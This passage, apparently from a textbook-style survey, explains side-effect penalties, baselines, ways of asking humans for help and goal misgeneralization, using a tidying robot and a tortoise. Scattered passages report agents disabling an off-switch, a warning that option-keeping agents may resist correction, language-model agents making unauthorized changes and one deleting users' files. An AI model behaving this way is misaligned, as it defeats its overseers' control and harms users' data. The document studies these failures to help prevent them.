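This is the average loss of reachability across all |S| states. A new kind of object increases the number of states. Suppose γ is 1 and the robot can undo everything it does in the room except an injury to the tortoise. Each arrangement of the room then gives two states, one with the tortoise healthy and one with it injured. The robot can reach all of these states before the shove, but only half of them if the shove injures the tortoise, so d is 0.5 and the robot takes the detour when β is above 0.8.

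The calculation gives 0.5 for the tortoise without anyone having to decide that tortoises matter, but it gives the same 0.5 for tearing a receipt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback. That would help, but someone would then have to decide how much tortoises matter.

In a 2018 experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent on a small grid had to push a box out of its way. The shortest path left the box stuck in a corner, and a slightly longer one left it movable. They trained each version of the agent 20 times, for 10,000 episodes each time. On a scale where 0 is the unsafe path and 1 the safe one, the simple penalty scored 0 and relative reachability scored close to 1. They chose β from eight values using a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. Nobody would have such a score for a house with an unexpected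 tortoise. The exact method also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a grid.

### The baseline problem

To say that the robot has left the room unchanged, the designer must choose what to compare it with. Each of the three usual choices can cause a different kind of bad behavior:

| Baseline | Comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the room when the robot began | the robot blocks the tortoise to stop it wandering off |
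| Inaction | the room if the robot had never acted | the robot saves a vase from falling, then breaks it |
| Stepwise inaction | the room if the robot had skipped its last action | the robot leaves a door open and the wind breaks a vase |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the first problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability took the sushi off the belt, because the starting state included an uneaten dish. Agents with either inaction baseline left it on the belt.

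In another test, the agent earned a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would then have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. Agents with discounted relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevents this by penalizing each change only once, when the agent makes it. Setting the discount to 1 also prevented it when the penalty covered only losses, because taking the vase off the belt was reversible and so carried no penalty.

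The door example comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent opens the door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A stepwise penalty can include this delayed effect by predicting what happens if the agent now does nothing. But the agent incurs that penalty when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to go back. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted.

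Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo an effect of the agent's own action. People want the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, because saving the vase was the task, while opening the door was only a means to reach the shop. A baseline doesn't contain information about which effects were the task and which were only a means to it.

An inaction baseline is also a poor guide when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash, and compared with that outcome a coffee spill adds nothing to the penalty.

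### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which don't have to include the true one. For each auxiliary reward, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn in total, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s. The method compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

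PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where λ is the weight of the penalty and SCALE(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose the tidying robot has ten auxiliary goals and could earn 1 from each of them. If injuring the tortoise would reduce three of these to zero, the penalty is 3 and the scale is 10, so the robot takes the detour when 0.3λ is above 0.4, or λ is above about 1.3.

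Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The possible side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. They used 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that planned with a perfect model of the world avoided all five side effects. An agent without a penalty caused the first three, and one with relative reachability and an inaction baseline disabled the off-switch and put the vase back on the belt. In further tests, five random rewards were enough.

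The off-switch shows why the method penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If the agent is about to be shut down, disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve compared with doing nothing, and an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch.

Random rewards can protect a tortoise because they assign different values to states that differ in the tortoise's condition. For more complex settings, Turner and colleagues suggest using a few tasks the agent has already learned, such as handling vases and cleaning, as auxiliary goals. A robot with only those goals would be penalized for moving the tortoise into the path of its vacuum cleaner, but not for injuring it in an empty corner.

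### Keeping future tasks possible

In their 2020 work, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a bonus for staying able to do whatever people ask for next. The bonus in state s is

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), summed over possible future tasks i

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from state s. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely. If the state includes the tortoise, some future tasks will require it to be healthy, so injuring it reduces the bonus.

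This bonus alone would also encourage the agent to take food away from someone who is eating it, since a future task might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has done nothing so far. If the agent needs n steps for a task and the copy needs n′, the value becomes γ^max(n, n′). The agent then gains nothing by keeping a task possible if it would have become impossible anyway. They prove that this removes any incentive to interfere in a world without chance. In such a world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

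The future-task bonus was tested on the sushi and box problems, on a grid with a vase in the way, and on puzzles in which the agent collects coins by pushing past boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so a bonus for being able to return to the start gave no protection, and agents with that bonus caused two side effects per episode in the two-box puzzle. Agents with the future-task bonus caused none there or on the other grids, but they took the sushi every time if the comparison copy was left out. The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects there, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus.

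Under all three measures, the tortoise has value because of what the robot could still do with it. If a shove frightens or hurts the tortoise but leaves no lasting injury, every future task remains possible, so the penalty is close to zero.

### The case for keeping options open

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a formal reason for this default. In a delayed specification game, a person knows the true reward, while the agent has only a probability distribution over possible rewards. The person later reveals the true reward, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can.

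If the chance of the reveal is p at every step, Turner and colleagues prove that the agent should act beforehand as though its reward were

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V(s)]

E[R(s)] is the average immediate reward over the possible true goals, and E[V(s)] is the average, over the same goals, of the most reward the agent could get from s once it knows the goal. The agent also discounts the future more heavily, with a factor of (1 − p)γ per step. It should therefore balance immediate reward against its ability to achieve many possible goals.

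The robot can have a reason to protect the tortoise even if it has no idea whether people want it healthy. Suppose one candidate goal subtracts 10 if the tortoise ends up injured, and an equally likely one subtracts 10 if it ends up healthy. If shoving the tortoise would injure it, the robot loses 5 on average by doing so. If the robot leaves it alone and the correct goal is then revealed, it can still satisfy either one, because it can injure a healthy tortoise but can't heal an injured one. Leaving the tortoise alone therefore reduces the average loss by 5r, where r is the chance that the correct goal is revealed before the end. The robot should take the detour if r is above 8%.

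If nobody will ever reveal the goal, the robot has no reason to keep its options open and should maximize its average reward. The argument therefore applies to a robot whose owners will correct it, but has little bearing on one that nobody supervises.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation by this standard in the crate and person grids, revealing the true goal at step 10. On 1,000 random goals, the cautious agent did better than an ordinary one 78% of the time in the crate grid but only 49% in the person grid, and the researchers don't know why. On the goal the designer had in mind, the cautious agent gained 472 and 495 points over the ordinary agent, respectively, while on the exact opposite goal it lost only 2 and 20.

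They did not prove that attainable utility preservation is the best strategy in such a game, and they call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science". They also warn that an agent that keeps its own options open may resist correction or move out of its owners' reach. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the agent cannot delay the reveal.

### Damage the robot cannot represent

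Every measure so far compares descriptions of the world. If the robot's description has no entry for the tortoise, the states before and after the shove differ only in the robot's own position, so the injury adds nothing to the penalty. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) makes this objection to attainable utility and future-task methods, which assume that the agent's description of the world is good enough to calculate the deviation. One of the paper's real cases is a robot vacuum cleaner that ran over animal feces and smeared them around the house as it cleaned.

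The description can include the tortoise without naming it. A detector that marks any unfamiliar object could add an entry for "something at this spot", and the robot could then calculate that a shove would move it. But an entry that records only position wouldn't register an injury that left the tortoise where it was. The description can also omit relations between objects. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The cord pulls the pitcher off the table, although the robot's arm never touches it.

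*Failing Gracefully* (2026) points out that large no-go zones needlessly limit where a household robot can work, which is a drawback of having it keep its distance from everything. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that people can help by changing the surroundings, which works even if the robot never learns about the side effect. For example, the family could put the tortoise in its pen before the robot starts.

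The problem is easier in software, where a program can log the changes an agent makes through its tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses such logs to check an agent's changes against a list of changes the user has authorized. Any other change is a violation, even if the goal never mentions the thing that changed.

The study gave 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that met the goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before changing anything. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. Some models added work nobody had requested, such as commenting on an internal ticket after replying to a customer. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the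 goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. These figures don't measure how much harm the changes did.

Another approach is to classify tools by whether their effects can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), people write a record for each tool, and a program uses the records to sort an agent's actions without consulting a model. This takes much less computation than working out which states remain reachable, but it depends on people describing each tool correctly.

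An agent may also fail to predict what its action will do. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. The model had full access to the computer and erased the entire home directory while trying to change a setting for a temporary directory. A side-effect penalty would have prevented this only if the model had predicted the deletion. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace tests.

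### Things that move and things that need help

A walking tortoise makes the baseline harder to calculate, because the robot has to predict where the animal would have gone on its own. The 2018 experiments gave the agent a perfect model for making this prediction. In the 2020 experiments, the agent learned what happens when it does nothing, and assumed that nothing changes in any state where it had not yet tried doing nothing. A robot with that assumption would treat the tortoise's first steps as a side effect of the robot's own actions.

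Even with a good model, the tortoise may turn aside because it sees the robot, and the room then differs increasingly from how it would have been if the robot had never acted. The stepwise baseline limits this by starting a new comparison at each step. Relative reachability without a discount also ignores any movement the robot could reverse, but it still counts one that leaves the tortoise out of reach under the sofa.

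Coding agents have a similar problem when a user edits files while the agent is working. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits, and it rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex during training for leaving the user's edits in place.

If a pipe is leaking or the tortoise is lying on its back, the robot ought to act, but the continuing damage counts as normal under an inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because the agent did not cause the damage, and the baseline is meant only to separate the agent's effects from everything else. A starting-state baseline would give the robot a reason to stop the leak, but it would do so by penalizing any change from the starting state, which is also why the agent in the restaurant took the sushi.

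Attainable utility preservation can discourage helping, because it penalizes improvements as well as losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only negative changes, and its agent is also meant to be altruistic. The robot could turn the tortoise over without a penalty, but each step lowers its reward by 0.1, so it would still need a positive reason to help. Dropping the penalty on gains also removes what stopped Turner and colleagues' agent from disabling its off-switch.

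### Setting the weight

With relative reachability, the tidying robot goes around the tortoise if β is above 0.8. If there is no detour, it leaves the toy on the floor only if β is above 2.8, because leaving it gives up 1.4 and the penalty is half of β. But the receipt has the same penalty as the tortoise, so a robot that leaves the toy to avoid the tortoise would also leave it to avoid tearing a receipt.

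In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete its task. Under that rule, in a room where the tortoise blocked the only route, β would end up just low enough for the robot to shove the tortoise. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes useful. In their 2019 tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so agents with λ above 1 never reached the goal.

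In the 2022 analysis, one version of the solution sets the weight on lost options to p/(1 − p), where p is the chance at each step that the person reveals the true goal. The designer would then set the weight by estimating how soon someone will correct the robot, which is easier than choosing an abstract number. The formula also needs a distribution over possible goals.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that replaces the weight with a slack, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. The tidying robot needs a slack of at least 0.4 to take the detour instead of shoving the tortoise. A slack is easier to explain to an owner than a weight, but they warn that the method puts the task first and is unsuitable when a side effect could be dangerous. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead raise the weight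 after each harmful action and lower it after safe ones until harm occurs no more often than a chosen rate. This requires someone or something to recognize the harm when it happens.

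## Asking a person about the new object

The tidying robot could ask someone in the household whether the tortoise matters, but asking is worthwhile only if the answer is likely enough to change the robot's plan.

### What an answer is worth

Let p again be the robot's probability that shoving the tortoise does 10 points of harm rather than none. A robot that knew the answer would score, on average,

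p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 1.4 = 1.4 − 0.4p

The value of asking is the expected value of perfect information, which is how much better the robot can do on average if it learns the answer before acting than if it acts without asking.

| Situation | p | Best plan without asking | Average with the answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour available | 0.02 | shove, 1.2 | 1.392 | 0.192 |
| Detour available | 0.1 | detour, 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
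| No detour | 0.1 | shove, 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.86 |

When there is a detour, an answer is always worth less than 0.4, because the robot can protect the tortoise without asking by giving up 0.4. The value is highest, at 0.384, when p is 0.04 and the two routes have the same average score. Without a detour, a robot with p = 0.1 would shove the tortoise unless it asked, since shoving scores 0.4 on average and leaving the toy scores 0. If each step of waiting carries the usual penalty of 0.1, it is worth waiting up to three steps for an answer when there is a detour and up to eight when there isn't.

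A worst-case planner would never give up any of its score to get an answer, because in the worst case the person says that the tortoise matters and the robot takes the detour it would have taken anyway. Some planners therefore minimize regret, which is how much higher the robot's score could have been if it had known the answer. Taking the detour without asking risks a regret of 0.4, and asking removes that risk. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares the two approaches in programs that ask about the reward as they go. Plans that minimized the largest possible regret came much closer to the true optimum than worst-case plans, although they took longer to compute. A program that minimizes regret can also stop asking once its largest possible regret is small enough.

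### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

The calculation above assumes that the robot already knows what might be wrong with shoving a tortoise. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), studies an agent that starts without that knowledge. Their example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

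Plaut and colleagues' agent can ask a mentor at any step, and the mentor demonstrates what to do. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same place and then act separately. An agent that enters Hell therefore accumulates regret at every later step. Plaut and colleagues point out that earlier reward guarantees for agents with mentors, including Cohen and Hutter's, compare the agent with the mentor only in situations the agent has reached. An agent in Hell does well by that standard, because the mentor could do no better there.

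To avoid asking at every step, the agent applies what it has learned to similar situations. Suppose that n numbers describe each state, that π(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and that μ(s, a) is the chance that action a avoids an irreparable mistake there. The agent relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

Here ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between states s and s′, and L is a constant. If the states are close, copying in s what the mentor did in s′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in s.

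At each step, the agent predicts the right action from the mentor's past answers. It then finds the nearest state in which it asked and the mentor took that action. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise, it acts on its prediction. It also sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions.

Plaut and colleagues prove that over T steps, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly in proportion to

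T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The agent's total regret and the number of times it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so its average regret per step and its rate of asking fall towards zero. The proof also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that isn't too complex.

The number of questions rises steeply with n, the count of numbers that describe the state. Without its constants, the formula gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, 534,000 when n is 10 and 934,000 when n is 100. A camera image contains far more than a hundred numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though they expect that starting it with recorded data would help considerably.

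A new kind of object that resembles a known one breaks the similarity assumption. Suppose the mentor has shown the robot that it may push a 12 cm toy, and the robot now meets a 12 cm tortoise. If its description of the room records only sizes and positions, the two states are almost identical, so the robot pushes the tortoise without asking. Suppose the push is safe for the toy but almost certain to harm the tortoise, and the two states are 0.01 apart. The assumption holds only if L is about 100, which makes the regret bound a hundred times weaker than with L = 1. If the descriptions are identical, no value of L is large enough.

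Plaut and colleagues reply that a suitable description would place such cases far apart. The agent doesn't need the description itself, but it must measure distances perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no current detector is close to perfect.

### Choosing the question

In a room full of unlisted things, the robot could ask far more questions than anyone would answer. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission.

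The program then finds the best plan for each possible set of permissions and doesn't ask about any feature that none of these plans would change. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross an office to reach a switch. A carpet, a door and two boxes are worth asking about, but another door and another box are not, because no good route disturbs them. The tidying robot could skip asking about a receipt behind the sofa for the same reason.

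If the user will answer only one question about a few features, the program picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, measured against the best question it could have asked. Suppose the tidying robot also has an 8-step route, worth 1.2, that crosses a pile of papers, and it can ask about only one obstacle:

| Question | Worst case for that question | Score | Score with the other question | Regret |
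|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I shove the tortoise? | no, but the papers don't matter | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| May I cross the papers? | no, but the tortoise doesn't matter | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The robot asks about the tortoise, but the rule doesn't account for how likely each answer is. If the robot is 99% sure that the family would object to the shove, asking about the tortoise gains 0.4 only 1% of the time, or 0.004 on average. If the papers are as likely to matter as not, asking about them gains 0.1 on average. A robot with reasonable probability estimates should use them to choose its question, as active inverse reward design does when it selects the most informative comparison of rewards.

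Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested their method on 1,500 random layouts of ten carpets in a six-by-six grid. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. A later paper by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the robot has no plan known to be safe, such as when the tortoise blocks the only route. The aim is to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

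### Asking when several options remain

Robots that plan with language models need a rule for when to ask a person, because these models are often confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents one called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and the model gives each option a probability.

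The designer calibrates the rule on a set of scenarios, typically 400, for which people have marked the right option. For each scenario, the program records 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. It then sets a threshold, q̂, so that a chosen share of these scores, such as 85%, are at or below it, with a small correction for the sample size. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. It acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if more than one remains.

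Suppose q̂ is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.55 to the detour, 0.3 to pushing past the tortoise and 0.1 to putting it in the box, the robot keeps the first two and asks the person.

This technique, conformal prediction, ensures that the right option stays on the list at about the chosen rate even if the model's probabilities are poor, though a poor model leads to more questions. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences but had been told only some of them. With KnowNo, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials.

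The guarantee applies only to scenarios from the same source as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover a tortoise if nothing like one appeared there. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model lists every object and that the person answers correctly. If the detector labels a tortoise as a toy, the agent may not ask about it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the statistical assumption behind the method is less plausible when each decision depends on earlier ones. KnowNo's version for longer tasks calibrates on whole sequences to reduce this problem.

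KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot samples ten possible movements and predicts how each would end. A vision-language model then picks from the predicted outcomes or answers "none of the above". If several outcomes remain after calibration, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls. This would suit a tidying robot if every movement it sampled would hit the tortoise, since a spoken answer could not fix that.

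Asking raised the robot's success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points. How often it asked depended heavily on how good the model's probabilities were. When the model reasoned step by step before rating the options, the robot in some cases asked almost every time. Yuan and colleagues reduced the number of questions by having the model first list what the person might want and how likely each possibility was.

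A robot can also ask a language model instead of a person. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a tidying robot that first decides whether it should put a new object away at all, and consults a language model when it is unsure. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but the answer again describes a typical household.

### How often language-model agents ask

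Software agents vary widely in how often they ask. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from the instructions for office, coding and tool-use tasks and let agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials on the tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on the coding tasks. Being able to ask raised the share of incomplete tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved from 47% to 78%, given three attempts at each.

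Newer models have replaced these, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found that more recent agents still seldom ask. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Averaged over six kinds of gap in the instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. The results depended on what was missing:

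| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Respected every constraint | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| A constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent without a goal gets stuck and has an obvious reason to ask, but one without a constraint can finish the job and never notice the gap, like the tidying robot when it meets the tortoise. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received the full instructions, success would have risen to 36.6% for missing goals but only to 3.2% for missing constraints. Some of the missing rules may have been impossible to guess, so the low compliance doesn't show that the agents were careless.

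### When to ask, and how often

An agent has to ask about the tortoise before shoving it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave software agents missing information at fixed points in their work. When tool-use tasks lacked a goal, the success rate was 0.78 if the agents received it a tenth of the way through, 0.50 at three tenths and 0.39 at seven tenths, compared with 0.40 if they never received it. On coding tasks, supplying a missing constraint still helped near the end, raising success from 0.56 to 0.68. But an injury to a tortoise is harder to undo than a mistake in code.

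While it waits, the robot can follow Zhang, Durfee and Singh's rule and treat silence as a refusal. It can put away other toys in the meantime so that it loses little time, or take the detour if the answer is slow. If nobody will ever answer, it has to rely on caution alone. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, shows that an agent can learn without a mentor by being cautious about unfamiliar inputs. If every input is far from anything familiar, however, the agent has no safe way to explore and can't learn this way.

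Asking early and often can interrupt the person. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses that let a robot see what they saw. When the robot asked the questions, people found it easier to keep track of what it still needed to learn than when they had to decide what to teach it. Because it asked during the task, they also didn't have to recall the situation afterwards. Eleven of the 18 liked this arrangement best, but some said the questions interrupted them, and overall workload didn't differ significantly.

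An agent can manage with fewer questions if it chooses them well. *Asking What Matters* (2026) presents a model for software tasks that matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by favoring relevant questions that users could answer. Cutting questions indiscriminately is less effective. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was a busy executive, it asked less than half as many questions as it did for a supervisor waiting to help, and lost about a third of the benefit of asking.

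Too many questions can also make the answers worse, because a tired owner may say "go ahead" without looking, even when the tortoise matters. Each such mistake lowers the score from 1.0 to −8.6. With p = 0.1, the robot does better to take the detour without asking if the owner makes this mistake in more than 37.5% of the cases where the tortoise matters.

### One tortoise or every tortoise

The robot could ask fewer questions if one answer covered every tortoise. Zhang, Durfee and Singh mostly assume that it doesn't, so the robot learns nothing about the next box when it gets permission to move one. They suggest asking about a single box if the designer knows that the same answer applies to all of them. In a home, similar objects often need different answers. Hu and colleagues designed their robot to learn about individual objects, such as which mug belongs to whom, because two similar mugs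 can have different owners and uses.

Extending a refusal to the whole kind is much safer than extending a permission. If the family tells the robot not to shove one tortoise and it then avoids them all, each unnecessary detour loses 0.4. If the family lets it shove a clockwork tortoise and it then shoves a live one, it loses 9.6 compared with the detour. Extending the permission is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 25 of the tortoises it meets later are live. The robot could ask whether the answer covers only this tortoise, but it would also need to know which actions the answer covers. A family that lets it nudge a tortoise aside may still object to it putting the tortoise in the toy box.

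### When the person has no preference yet

A person may have a preference about the tortoise that they have never mentioned. The owner of a mug knows whose it is and what it is for, but has no reason to say so until a robot picks it up. The robot can find out by asking one clear question.

But a family that received a tortoise this morning may have no view about whether a robot can nudge it. The methods above don't allow for this. Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume the user has already sorted every feature into those the robot may change and those it may not. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work has a fixed policy from the start, and KnowNo assumes the person has a goal in mind. The ACE algorithm relies on a person to choose between possible extensions of a goal.

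A question works by ruling out some of the preferences a person might have. If the person has no preference, asking repeatedly can't reveal one. Suppose the family answers "yes" or "no" at random, and the robot assumes that each answer has a 90% chance of reflecting a settled preference. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds of "yes" by nine, and each "no" divides them by nine. After 100 questions, one answer will typically be ahead by about eight. The robot's odds would then be 9⁸, or about 43 million to one, in favor of a preference the family doesn't have.

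A better-designed robot would consider that the person might have no settled preference, and would notice when their answers conflicted. Conflicting answers would give it a reason to stop asking, but wouldn't show it what to do with the tortoise. It might also miss the lack of a settled preference, because people often repeat their first answer to be consistent.

The family needs information and time more than further questions. The robot could explain that a nudge might tip the tortoise over, then take the detour for now and ask again in a week. It would have to word the question carefully, because someone without a firm view may agree to "move the obstacle" but refuse to "push the tortoise". A robot that gets 0.4 more whenever the answer is yes also has an incentive to call the tortoise an obstacle.

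## Training agents to cope with new kinds of object

The planning and asking methods described so far follow rules that a designer writes down. Many agents are instead trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive rewards and adjust a neural network so that rewarded behavior becomes more likely. The finished network, called a policy, picks actions without calculating any reward, so a designer can't work out from the numbers 2, 0.1 and 10 what a trained tidying robot will do about a tortoise. That depends on what the network learned in rooms without tortoises.

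### What training leaves undecided

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on simple video games and then changed the games slightly. In CoinRun, the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

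They call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward left nothing out, unlike one that omits the tortoise. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the agents, which each had one network for choosing actions and another for predicting reward. The predictions were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. A tidying robot's own estimate of how bad it is to shove a tortoise might therefore be a poor guide to whether it will shove one.

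One of their maze experiments is closer to the tortoise's case because it involves an unfamiliar object. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, in a sample of 102 that excluded cases where the line was in its way. Training had given it no reason to prefer color to shape, so this was a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. As with Armstrong's carbon-13, the old goal didn't determine what to do, and the choice came from some built-in tendency of the network. A tidying robot trained with bright toys and pale vases might box a bright green tortoise and steer around a pale one.

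An agent can learn a substitute for the true goal even if the two don't match perfectly during training. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for telling a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. For a path τ that the agent takes, p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over the possible rewards. The probability of the path under policies with no goal, again averaged, is p_dev(τ). The agent has misgeneralized if it earns little of the true reward and, on average,

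p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

On a small grid, this test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and a 7% probability for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior, and more variation improved it further. Much more variation was necessary in mazes, where agents trained with a piece of cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the area in which the cheese could appear during training was quite large. A designer also has to know what to vary. Moving a coin around is easy, but a designer who hasn't thought of tortoises can't put them in the training rooms.

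### Choosing between two learned goals

ACE, the algorithm from Aligned AI, looks for competing goals before the agent settles on one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the game *CoinRun* on levels where the coin was at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved pictures of its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards that both fit the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

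A person can tell the candidates apart by looking at a picture that each one scores highly, and can then choose the coin. This choice is a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward, and Armstrong and colleagues tested it on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves or jumps right | 55.5% |
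| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent did little better than the simple program, so it probably got most of its coins by running into them. Averaging the two candidates achieved about 60% of ACE's gain over the simple program without anyone answering a question.

ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the totals combine levels where it pursued the wrong goal with levels where an obstacle stopped it. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it finds two candidates that really differ. Published methods with the same aim train several models on the same labeled examples and penalize them for making similar predictions about unlabeled ones.

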